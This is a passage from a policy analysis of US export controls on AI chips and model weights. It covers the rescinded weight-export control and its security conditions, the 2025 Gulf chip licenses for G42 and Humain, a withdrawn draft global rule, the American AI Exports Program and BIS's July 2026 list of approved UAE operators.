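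The control also applied to foreign developers. If a French company trained a model above the threshold in France on chips covered by the EAR, it would have needed a US license to send the weights to a company in Brazil. An Indian company that trained such a model on rented servers in Virginia would have needed a license to send its own weights to Mumbai, and BIS would have denied it by default. BIS told US cloud providers to ask such customers about their export plans, and warned that a provider that helped train the model could be aiding a violation.

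Permanent employees of companies from the United States and the listed allies could work with the weights regardless of their nationality. They did not need the license that export rules often require before a foreign national sees controlled technology.

### Storage, training and interfaces at approved sites

For approved operators, BIS added several conditions to the general security standard. Operators had to give model weights the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability in the US government's system for classifying information. The first two ratings make sense for a file that an attacker might steal or secretly alter. But high availability normally means keeping backups, and each backup of the weights is another copy to guard.

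Operators also had to store weights on devices that no other organization used or kept data on. In an ordinary cloud, several customers may share a machine, and one of them may gain access to another's files. BIS did not say whether the chips running a model counted as storage. These chips hold the weights in memory while they process customers' questions, so a very strict reading of the rule would have made it impossible to sell access to the model.

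The ban on training 4E091 models outside the listed countries without permission applied to training "in whole or in part", so operators could not avoid it by splitting the work between, for example, Riyadh and Virginia. For a model the size of Grok 4, the 25 percent allowance for fine-tuning was 1.25 × 10^26 operations, more than the threshold for controlling a new model. The allowance would have permitted nearly any commercial fine-tuning and much work that most developers would call training.

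One condition limited how fast data could leave. Operators had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, determine how high an output rate it needed, and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the weights in six months or less, the interface had to be narrow and have a defined purpose, such as answering customers' questions. The operator also had to review it thoroughly and secure it against extraction.

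For 1 terabyte of weights, the dividing line works out as follows:

**1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds in six months ≈ 63,000 bytes per second**

That is about 63 kilobytes a second, which is very slow for a data center. A common 10-gigabit network connection could move the whole file in under 14 minutes. It is also slow for a commercial chatbot. If each reply produces about 400 bytes of text a second, 160 people using the service at once would exceed the limit. Practically every interface serving the public would therefore have needed the narrow design and the review.

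The test mattered more for connections that customers never see, such as those for backups, repairs and software debugging. Engineers often give these connections broad permissions for convenience. Under the standard, an operator had to make them very slow or restrict what they could do. Either change would make it harder for an intruder with a stolen password to copy the weights before anyone noticed.

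BIS left two gaps in its limit on transfer speeds. It applied the limit to each interface separately, so ten interfaces running at 60 kilobytes a second would all have complied, although together they could move a terabyte in about 19 days. It also did not say whether to measure the weights at full size. Developers can often shrink a model to a quarter of its size with a modest loss of quality, and a thief who first shrank a one-terabyte model this way could copy it in only about 46 days at 63 kilobytes a second. A limit on all traffic leaving the site, based on the smallest useful version of the model, would have worked better.

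Output limits also can't stop someone from training a new model on an existing model's answers, because this requires no copy of the weights and every answer leaves through an approved interface.

### How secure the sites would have been

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the think tank RAND, contains the best-known scale for judging these defenses. It defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

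| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organizations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND advised developers to keep weights on a small number of monitored systems, cut the number of people with access and harden the interfaces. The BIS conditions followed much of this advice, although BIS did not assign them a security level. A well-run site that met them might have reached SL3. SL4 is much harder to reach because a state can use software flaws that nobody else knows about, tamper with equipment before delivery or threaten an employee's family. The host government poses a particular risk to a foreign site because it may be able to send its own people in openly.

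Developers did not promise much more in their published policies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers but not sophisticated state operations against the company, a goal of about SL3. It also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, the same basic idea as the six-month test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

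These were the companies' own goals, which are weaker evidence than a test by outside attackers. There is even less public evidence about overseas sites. The CSIS researchers who toured G42 and Khazna's data center did not rate its security on RAND's scale.

### What protects weights after the rescission

The November 2026 rule removed 4E091 from the EAR, along with the related foreign direct product rule and license exception, according to Holland & Knight. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as covering chips, servers and remote computing, and does not mention weights. In some cases, an exporter must now consider whether a data center's customer supplies models to Chinese companies. This may discourage deliberate sales, but it does not require the data center to secure its files.

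Some general export rules probably still apply. Unpublished US technology with no specific classification normally remains under the EAR, and its owner needs a license to send it to an embargoed country or a company on the Entity List. A US developer could therefore break these rules by giving its weights to Huawei, but not merely by storing them insecurely in a country where it needs no license.

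License conditions can fill part of this gap. BIS could require dedicated devices or the six-month test before it lets an exporter ship chips to a foreign site, and may already have done so in licenses it keeps secret. But such conditions would apply only to the site and the companies named in the license. If a developer put its weights in a data center with older chips, or in a country where chip exports need no license, BIS would have no chip license application to which it could attach conditions.

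The developer's own policy can cover those places. The policy Anthropic had in force in May 2025 required it to document how models would meet its security requirements even at a partner's site. This is useful because the developer knows what its weights are worth and can refuse to send them. But a company that wants to enter a new market has a reason to accept a weaker site, and it can rewrite its policy without asking BIS.

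Encryption gives the developer some control over the weights after they arrive abroad. OpenAI proposed in 2024 that weights should stay encrypted until they reach an authorized chip. Nvidia's H100 already supported a version of this, called confidential computing. The chip proves that it is genuine and is running approved software, and the developer's system then sends it the decryption key. If the developer stops trusting the site, it can refuse to send further keys, leaving the operator with files it cannot read.

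These systems are weakest against people who can touch the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's main processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems. They could then make a server appear to have Nvidia's protections switched on when it did not. A technician at the data center can install such a device, so the developer still needs locked cabinets and trustworthy staff, or something like the separate "vault" that Microsoft proposed for the UAE.

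### Whether export law should control weights

Export law fits model weights better than rented computing power because a company that copies weights to a server in Abu Dhabi is sending something abroad. A provider that rents out computing power, WilmerHale notes, sends its customer no goods, software or technology. A control on transferring weights also applies to the developer, wherever the chips came from, and lets BIS require the same security from competing companies.

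The obvious weakness of a license requirement is that thieves will ignore it. It can reduce the number of foreign copies and improve the defenses around them, but 4E091 set no security conditions for copies that stayed in the United States. A Chinese intelligence service could therefore ignore a well-guarded site in Frankfurt and attack the developer's office in California. Officials would also have had trouble detecting violations, since a file can cross a border without a customs declaration.

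The threshold counted training operations, which were a reasonable way to pick out the largest models in January 2025 but were always likely to become a worse guide to which weights were dangerous. A week after BIS announced the framework, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3 that competed with much more expensive American models. Developers have also improved their models by letting them compute for longer before answering, which adds nothing to the training count.

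Open models further weaken the case for strict controls on closed ones, because the controls protect a smaller advantage if anyone can download a model nearly as good. BIS allowed for this with a threshold that rose as open models improved, but the gap between open and closed models could close in one field and stay wide in another. Comparing models by their average scores on common tests might have exempted a closed model that was unusually good at finding software flaws.

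The security conditions were more valuable than the worldwide license requirement. A foreign site can put weights on dedicated machines and restrict its interfaces whether the developer used 10^25 or 10^27 operations to train the model. BIS could use chip licenses to apply those conditions to any model whose theft would cause serious harm, without requiring an Indian company to apply for a license to transfer its own model's weights to India.

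## The 2025 Gulf licenses and the turn to negotiated assurances

After the Commerce Department shelved the AI Diffusion Framework in May 2025, no rule in force set how many chips foreign companies could get or what they had to do to get them. But the 2023 rules still required exporters to have licenses to ship chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and BIS could attach conditions to each license. The terms were therefore negotiated with each government and each buyer.

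The Biden administration had already exchanged chips for security promises. According to CSIS, it had assumed that foreign governments would accept burdensome procedures to get superior US technology. The Trump administration kept the exchange but dropped the published limits, and also sought investment in the United States.

### From the May announcements to the November approvals

President Trump's trip to the Gulf in May 2025 brought the first announcements. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, would get 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, and that G42 would also get more access. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, later called the remaining US approvals "formalities", according to the trade publication Capacity, but they took until November.

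In October, the US government cleared chip exports to the UAE first for American operators such as Oracle, leaving out G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoun and G42 executives had traveled to Washington repeatedly that year to make their case. The Biden administration had also preferred American operators. It required Microsoft to control the hardware behind its deal with G42, according to The Decoder, although Semafor says that G42 obtained some licenses of its own at the time.

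On 19 November 2025, Commerce announced that G42 and Humain could buy advanced chips themselves (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product.

A GB300 performs about 5,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, two and a half times as many as an H100, so 35,000 GB300s match nearly 90,000 H100s. That is well above the abandoned framework's basic cap for a whole country.

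Around the time of the approval, Humain announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 units of Nvidia's latest technology over three years, according to SpaceDaily. BIS had approved about 6 percent of that number, so Humain had a strong reason to comply with the security conditions while it waited for the rest.

### What is public about the terms

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the conditions only in general terms. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor compliance. BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which may mean that some details remained open when Commerce announced the approvals.

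Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that the wider US agreements with the two countries included terms against diversion to foreign adversaries. Her sources would not describe the specific conditions on the licenses. The table combines the official statement with what the companies and the press have disclosed.

| Subject | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|
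| Security | "Rigorous" requirements, and G42's account of its own controls | "Rigorous" requirements |
| Reporting | Required, but contents and frequency are secret | Required, but contents and frequency are secret |
| Customers | G42 says it screens them | No specific term disclosed |
| Chinese equipment | Earlier promise to divest from Huawei | Promise not to buy from Huawei |
| Host government | US–UAE agreement has terms against diversion | US–Saudi agreement has terms against diversion |

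The companies made the promises about Huawei. BIS may have turned them into license conditions, but neither BIS nor the companies have said so. But Amin described Humain's promise as one of several detailed guarantees the company had given US officials, according to The Japan Times (2025). Taken literally, the promise would still let Humain buy network equipment from ZTE, another Chinese company on the FCC's list of security risks.

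Most of the information an outsider would need to judge the licenses is not public. It is not publicly known whether G42 and Humain face the training ban reported for Microsoft's 2024 license, or whether they must give BIS their customer lists, admit inspectors or exclude particular staff. Brad Smith said that Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions" for its own 2025 approvals, but that description is of little help unless the conditions are known.

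Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a site's alarms and network would help an attacker, and a customer list may contain commercial secrets. These reasons don't apply to a general rule about which customers an operator must refuse, and BIS had published such rules in January 2025. Even supporters of larger Gulf exports saw a case for more openness. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicizing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for future sales.

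Commerce was slightly more specific a year later, when it agreed to authorize up to 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028. Its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), lists requirements on physical access, remote access and customer screening, "like prior deals" in the region. G42 and Humain probably face requirements on the same subjects, though the phrase could mean only that the earlier deals also had rigorous security terms.

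### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 has disclosed more about its security than Commerce has. In November 2025, it announced that its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a system for housing US chips, would govern the newly licensed chips, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

G42 says it restricts physical and network access, screens staff, monitors continuously, logs activity, and keeps regulated equipment separate. It says these controls follow the "principles" of NIST Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue BIS used for its January 2025 standard. Semafor reports that G42 also screens customers and visitors, and uses only hardware made by Western countries. That presumably means Western companies, since Nvidia's advanced chips come largely from factories in Taiwan. Civilian US agencies have for years used G42's encryption standard,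 FIPS 140-2, which Semafor calls "military-level".

It is unclear how closely US officials have examined the system. G42 described the RTE as "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines in an announcement carried in Dubai Eye 103.8's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, but Commerce did not mention it in its own statement. The State Department later acknowledged G42's progress on its "already operational" environment, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

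This is good evidence that the system exists and that US officials know about it, but weak evidence that it would stop a capable attacker. Neither government has published an assessment. Following a catalogue's principles is also a weaker requirement than the January 2025 standard, which included yearly outside assessments.

G42 has since announced plans for a "common operating picture", a continuous record of where its US chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. It intends to verify the chips' location and to track computing work cryptographically, down to individual tokens. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. In April 2026, the State Department still described G42 and its US partners as "exploring" the approach.

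Location checks would be useful against diversion, since an operator could not easily hide that it had moved a rack of servers. Enforcing customer rules by tracking tokens is harder, because a token count can show that an account used a model heavily but not that the company behind it has a Chinese parent. G42 would also be collecting evidence about its own conduct, so the records would be much more convincing if BIS could verify them without relying on G42's staff.

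### Investment as part of the bargain

Security was only part of the negotiations over G42's license. In October 2025, while the company was waiting for approval, Semafor reported that it had few security improvements left to offer because its procedures already met industry standards. Commerce approved the license the next month. The two sides may still have agreed on stricter terms in private, and the political risk analyst Rachel Ziemba had suggested that the delay might reflect "bandwidth issues" in the administration.

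The UAE had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Saudi Arabia had committed $600 billion. The October approvals for American operators came after the UAE agreed to make reciprocal investments. Commerce announced the November approvals the week the Saudi crown prince visited Washington to deepen economic ties. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised the company would "continue to match in the US" what it built in the UAE, and Humain said it was expanding into American data centers.

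Commerce also linked Qatar's chip deal to a $1.2 trillion economic partnership from May 2025. Qatar's commerce ministry said the agreement would encourage "reciprocal investments", according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*, but the Qatari account listed no financial commitments for it.

Investment in American data centers can serve a security purpose. If G42 builds as much computing power in the United States as in the UAE, at least half of the combined capacity stays under US jurisdiction. For a similar reason, the AI Diffusion Framework required US companies with UVEU status to keep half their computing power in the United States. Assets there also give the investor something to lose, because the US government might be able to freeze them after a serious breach.

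Most other investment has little to do with protecting chips. A Saudi fund that buys American office buildings does nothing to keep a Chinese military supplier off Humain's servers. The money could even weaken enforcement, since US officials might overlook a breach to avoid losing the next investment. Asking for investment also puts a safe country with little capital at a disadvantage against a riskier one with a large sovereign wealth fund.

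There is no public evidence that the Gulf states paid for weaker security terms, but because the terms are secret, nobody outside the negotiations can rule it out. Commerce could largely dispel the suspicion by publishing minimum security conditions that no amount of investment could change.

### The draft global rule

In early 2026, Commerce considered applying the Gulf approach worldwide. It sent a draft rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to other agencies in late February. The rule would have required companies to get US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

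Alper and Nellis, writing for Reuters, described a document in which the terms became more demanding as the number of chips rose:

| Number of chips | Terms under consideration |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Possible exemption from licensing if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents them from joining a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
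| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers, or security guarantees |

An order the size of Humain's would have required government assurances. According to the document, the administration had already required them from Saudi Arabia.

Increasing scrutiny with the size of the order makes sense, because a large cluster can do more harm in the wrong hands. The top tier is harder to defend, because Reuters described investment and security guarantees as alternatives, so a government might have been able to offer investment instead of a guarantee on the largest orders. Such buyers would presumably still have had to meet the requirements for smaller orders, but this is unclear from the Reuters summary. The summary also gives the thresholds in chips rather than TPP. If BIS had counted chips, 100,000 GB300s would have faced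 the same terms as 100,000 much slower H100s.

Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden who had moved to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the proposal could help address chip diversion to China and make the most powerful sites more secure. But he thought the worldwide license requirement was too broad and raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies. The draft left out model weights, which the Biden framework had tried to protect.

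Commerce said publicly that it was discussing "formalizing" the approach of its Middle East agreements, and that the result would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. Some people who knew the draft rule thought it also looked quite burdensome, according to *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026).

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, 15 days after it appeared on a government website as pending review. Republic World (2026) quoted a US official as saying that the rule "was always a draft". A former official attributed the withdrawal to differing views within the administration.

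### The American AI Exports Program

Commerce had more success standardizing what American companies offered. President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of Commerce that promotes US exports, invited proposals in April 2026. Fudan University describes the program and the draft BIS rule as parallel initiatives, a useful distinction because BIS, not ITA, decides whether to license sales.

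To join, a group of companies had to offer a complete package of hardware, data services, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set several conditions:

- US content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value.
- US owners should normally hold at least 51 percent of the company that owns the AI model, with a separate arrangement for open models.
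- No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in, or majority-owned from, a "country of concern" such as China.
- The group must describe its security measures and the American or comparable standards they meet.

Successful groups can get help from US diplomats, referrals for government financing and priority in license reviews. ITA does not guarantee them a license, but priority could still be valuable, since Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) mentions reports of large licensing backlogs and staff departures at Commerce.

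Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026, Commerce selected 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 2026). By then the government was calling AI "super intelligence" (SI) and had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. A second phase, open from 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering the full package (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

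The program mostly controls who sells the technology. A group does not have to name a buyer, so Commerce can select its package without knowing who will own the data center, work there or rent the chips. BIS still has to settle those questions for each license. Excluding Chinese partners removes one source of risk, and a company may be able to reuse its security plan across applications.

In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to use the program as economic statecraft instead of "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". The administration could do that by giving priority only to groups whose foreign customers accept a common set of security conditions. Companies would then compete for a benefit they want, and BIS would have less to negotiate from scratch.

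### Rules and bargains compared

Negotiated conditions fit local risks better than a single worldwide limit does. G42 had years of Chinese partnerships to unwind, while Humain was a new company that could promise never to install Huawei equipment. BIS can also approve a small first order and see how the operator behaves before deciding on the next. The framework left less room for such adjustments, though it allowed BIS to add conditions for individual NVEUs.

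The lack of a published limit both helps and hurts companies planning data centers. Humain could hope for 600,000 chips without a fixed cap, but it could not know when approval would come or what the next license would require. A developer needs land, power and financing long before the servers arrive, so an unexplained delay of six months can be expensive. The framework had given buyers published limits to plan around, but its abandonment made those plans worthless.

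Private deals also make it hard to tell whether similar buyers get similar treatment. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) contrasts Qatar's 300,000 chips with 35,000 each for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. That comparison overstates the gap, because 200,000 of Qatar's chips are for sites that US companies operate, and Microsoft and Oracle had separate approvals for the UAE. The closest comparison is between state-owned QAI, which can receive up to 100,000 chips, and G42 or Humain, which can each receive the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Commerce has not explained the difference or what it counts as an "advanced chip" in Qatar.

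Officials may have good reasons for the difference. QAI's approval came a year later and runs through 2028, and BIS may have learned from the earlier licenses. But a government that sees its neighbor get nearly three times as many chips will probably ask for the same, and without published criteria Commerce will have trouble explaining why that government should accept less.

Neither approach has proved very durable. The administration stopped enforcing the framework with only an announcement. Bilateral deals give the other government a reason to object if Washington changes its mind, and the US and UAE governments now have a working group where they can raise objections. In March 2026, the United States reaffirmed the UAE's access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". But BIS can still revoke individual licenses, and Qatar's deal runs only through 2028, just before the next presidential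 term begins.

The best arrangement would probably combine published minimum conditions with private terms for each site's risks. Operators and their competitors would know the basic requirements, and BIS could still ask more of a company with a history like G42's. BIS moved toward published terms in July 2026, when it adopted a list of approved operators for the UAE.

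## The UAE list of approved operators, July 2026

In July 2026, BIS published a list of organizations that can receive covered chips in the United Arab Emirates without a license and with no limit on quantity. The list covers the UAE government, two Emirati companies and eight American ones. The rule behind it, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July, and BIS formally published it on 14 July.

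### A favored country that still needs licenses

BIS removed the UAE from two groups of countries that face extra controls because of chemical, biological and missile proliferation. It moved the country into Group A:5, which gets the most generous license exceptions, citing the UAE's export controls and its help in the US war against Iran. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* compares the UAE's new position to that of European countries, South Korea and India.

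The older license requirement for chips did not apply to countries in Group A:5, so moving the UAE into that group would by itself have exempted every buyer there. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name. A shipment is exempt only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives it) and all the end users are on the approved list. The purchaser and any intermediaries do not have to be listed, according to Mondaq. A leasing company in Dubai could therefore buy servers for Microsoft to run, but Microsoft could not take delivery of servers that an unlisted bank planned to run.

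At first, part of this exemption had a weak legal basis. BIS wrote it into the regulation only for 3A090.b, the less powerful class of chips. For 3A090.a, which includes the chips most in demand for large data centers, BIS stated only in the preamble that it would not enforce the license requirement against approved recipients. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule put a UAE license requirement for both classes into the regulations, with an exception for approved entities.

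BIS estimated that its July rule would avoid about 50 license applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. The time saved matters far more to operators, because a license could take months. Industry analysts thought the wider access to chips could be worth billions of dollars.

### Three routes to approval

UAE government agencies are approved automatically, BIS named ten companies in the rule, and other companies can apply.

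| Recipient | Route | Chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under STA | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Automatic | Yes | Yes | No date set |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Named in the rule | Yes | Yes | No date set |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Named in the rule for 270 days | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
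| Other companies in the UAE | Request for an advisory opinion | If approved | If approved | Depends on the approval |

Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is a license exception for sensitive exports to close US partners. It covers some military and space equipment, as well as security equipment for data centers, such as thermal cameras.

The government's approval does not cover its contractors or state-owned companies, as Mondaq points out. The Ministry of Defense can receive chips without a license, but the telecom company e&, which signed a new memorandum with Huawei in 2024, needs its own approval. BIS approved all subsidiaries of the eight US companies, but in the Emirati group G42 it named only G42 itself, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. The list does not name Khazna, the data center developer in which G42 has held a majority stake.

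A company can ask to be added to the list by requesting an advisory opinion, a procedure BIS normally uses to answer questions about how its rules apply to a proposed transaction. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS says it will weigh national security, foreign policy, and the applicant's record and ability to comply.

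The July rule does not require the customer lists, network designs and staff-vetting plans that BIS demanded under the October 2024 program, and it does not mention the Defense and Energy Departments. Officials can still ask for more information, but 30 days is very little time to examine a data center's security and visit the site.

BIS left MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, off the list but said it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving the company, without explaining why. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family, for a $2 billion investment. Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs G42, and others had agreed to buy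 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million.

The White House denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Congress that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the Trump family or World Liberty executives. These business ties do not show that BIS approved an unsafe recipient, but BIS could more easily defend its choices if it had published the security criteria it used.

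### G42, Core42 and the April 2027 deadline

In the preamble, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply for approval if they did not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The list itself does not contain this condition. Under the list, their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 might therefore still need BIS to act before the deadline, even if it became a U.S. company.

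BIS did not define a "U.S. company". Export control specialists had never seen such a requirement and did not know how G42 could meet it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 might only have to register in a US state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to American investors. A compromise might put the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate, US-controlled board.

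Elsewhere in the chip rules, BIS usually considers where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. For instance, it uses this test to exempt US companies from the new license requirement in five other countries. Under the same test, registering G42 in Delaware would not make it a US company if its headquarters and parent stayed in Abu Dhabi.

Before the rule came out, Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become mostly American-owned, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. Nothing had been settled by early November. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all requirements, but declined to discuss its plans. If G42 stays Emirati-owned, it can still ask BIS to renew its approval.

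American ownership would also hurt G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI", promising governments in the Middle East and Africa that they will keep legal and political control over the work they run on its computers. US warrants can reach data that American companies hold abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" that offer.

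The security benefit of a sale depends on what changes besides the shareholders. New owners could replace G42's managers, inspect its customer records and move control of its systems to the United States. But if the same people ran the company from the same offices, the sale would do little to stop a disloyal technician or identify a customer with a hidden Chinese owner. BIS did not state which of these changes it wanted.

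The temporary approval also gives G42 a reason to buy quickly. Commerce limited the company to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips in November 2025, but the July approval has no limit. G42 can take delivery of as many chips as it can buy, house and power before April 2027, and ending the approval would not let BIS remove chips already delivered.

### What a listed company still has to do

The published list does not require a company to meet a security standard, report to BIS, screen its customers or admit inspectors. It also does not restrict the chips to a particular building. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42 and gave no addresses for the American companies. In the 2024 program, by contrast, operators could receive chips only at approved sites.

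The restrictions in Part 744 of the EAR still apply, so certain dangerous uses and users require a license even if the goods would otherwise need none. A supplier that knew its chips were for a company headquartered in China could not use the list to send them to Microsoft. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises companies to keep checking for restricted parties, prohibited uses and sanctions, and to keep their records.

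BIS did not say whether a customer who rents computing power from a listed company counts as an "end user". It had long treated such rentals as a service, so a shop in Dubai that uses Amazon's cloud presumably need not be listed. The restrictions on customers therefore come mainly from Part 744. In November 2026, BIS added a control on data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The control applies worldwide, even if the data center takes on the customer after the chips arrive, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

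The November control is looser in one respect than the training ban reported for Microsoft's 2024 license in the UAE, because the control applies only above the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Below that threshold, it does not itself stop a listed company from renting chips to a Chinese company to train a model.

The July rule may also have ended conditions in older licenses, because license conditions generally bind only while the goods still need a license. Microsoft's staff restrictions and the "rigorous" security and reporting terms in G42's 2025 license could therefore have lapsed for chips that the exemption covers. BIS did not address this in the rule, though it should have if it meant to keep those conditions.

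Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said G42 would keep its Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed with advice from Microsoft and the US government. He called the idea that the company would now relax its security "inaccurate", according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). G42 has a good commercial reason to keep this promise while it waits for renewal. But the list requires neither this environment nor the company's planned tracking of its chips, which State Department official Jacob Helberg called a "voluntary" pilot, according to Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026).

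Other conditions may exist in private agreements. Microsoft and G42 have a 2024 contract, and the US and UAE governments agreed to cooperate on AI in May 2025. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. But outsiders can't tell whether any of these arrangements gives US officials the right to inspect a particular data center or see its customer list.

BIS published few conditions for the chips, as a comparison with the thermal cameras shows. If Oracle uses License Exception STA to import one of these cameras for a data center, it must meet the exception's published terms. It can import the data center's AI chips without meeting those terms, because the chips need neither a license nor an exception.

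### Whether an American operator is a safeguard

BIS presumably trusts the eight US companies partly because it can punish them at home, where US courts can reach their executives, bank accounts and most valuable assets. Microsoft would be foolish to risk its worldwide business for one customer in Abu Dhabi. The threat of punishment still works after a company has all the chips it needs.

Large cloud companies also have experienced security teams, and several already run services that meet FedRAMP High. They can manage customer accounts from the United States and keep copies of activity logs there. If an employee in the UAE erases the local logs, investigators will still have the copies. If a company discovers that a customer is secretly working for a Chinese military supplier, staff in Seattle can close the account without waiting for anyone in Abu Dhabi.

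But these benefits depend on how a company runs its data centers, and BIS approved companies rather than data centers. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle have long sold cloud services to governments, while OpenAI has relied heavily on data centers that other companies run. Under the list, an American company could also have a local partner handle repairs, hire the guards or manage the network.

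The site is under UAE law no matter who owns the servers, so local authorities could enter the building or pressure employees. American companies can also make bad staffing decisions. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by US staff who often lacked the expertise to check their work. Microsoft stopped the practice within days of the report. Since this happened in systems for the US military, having an American operator is not enough evidence that a commercial site in the Gulf is secure.

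An American operator can misjudge its customers too. A Singapore company with a concealed Chinese owner may look as respectable to Amazon as to G42. In 2024, Reuters found public tender documents in which Chinese institutions sought access to advanced US chips through cloud services. Some of the documents named Amazon's cloud, which the institutions used Chinese intermediaries to reach. Reuters did not show that Amazon had broken the law, but the documents show how a customer can reach an operator through another company.

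Operators also have a financial reason not to examine their customers closely. If a company rents out chips for $2 an hour each, a customer that uses 10,000 of them all year brings in about $175 million. The risk of US penalties should outweigh that revenue if the company expects officials to discover a violation, but without regular reports or inspections, it may not.

The list also gives its members a commercial advantage. A smaller US cloud company can apply to join, but its customers may not want to wait while BIS decides. Emirati companies without approval can apply for their own licenses or rent from a listed competitor. The list could therefore strengthen a few large companies that already dominate the cloud market, even if a smaller competitor has better security.

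The arguments for an American operator do not explain why BIS also approved every UAE government agency. US officials cannot fine the Emirati armed forces or arrest their commanders as easily as they can punish Microsoft. BIS was relying on the alliance with the UAE instead of the threat of punishment. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner against Iran, but that this did not necessarily mean it could "keep a data center secure".

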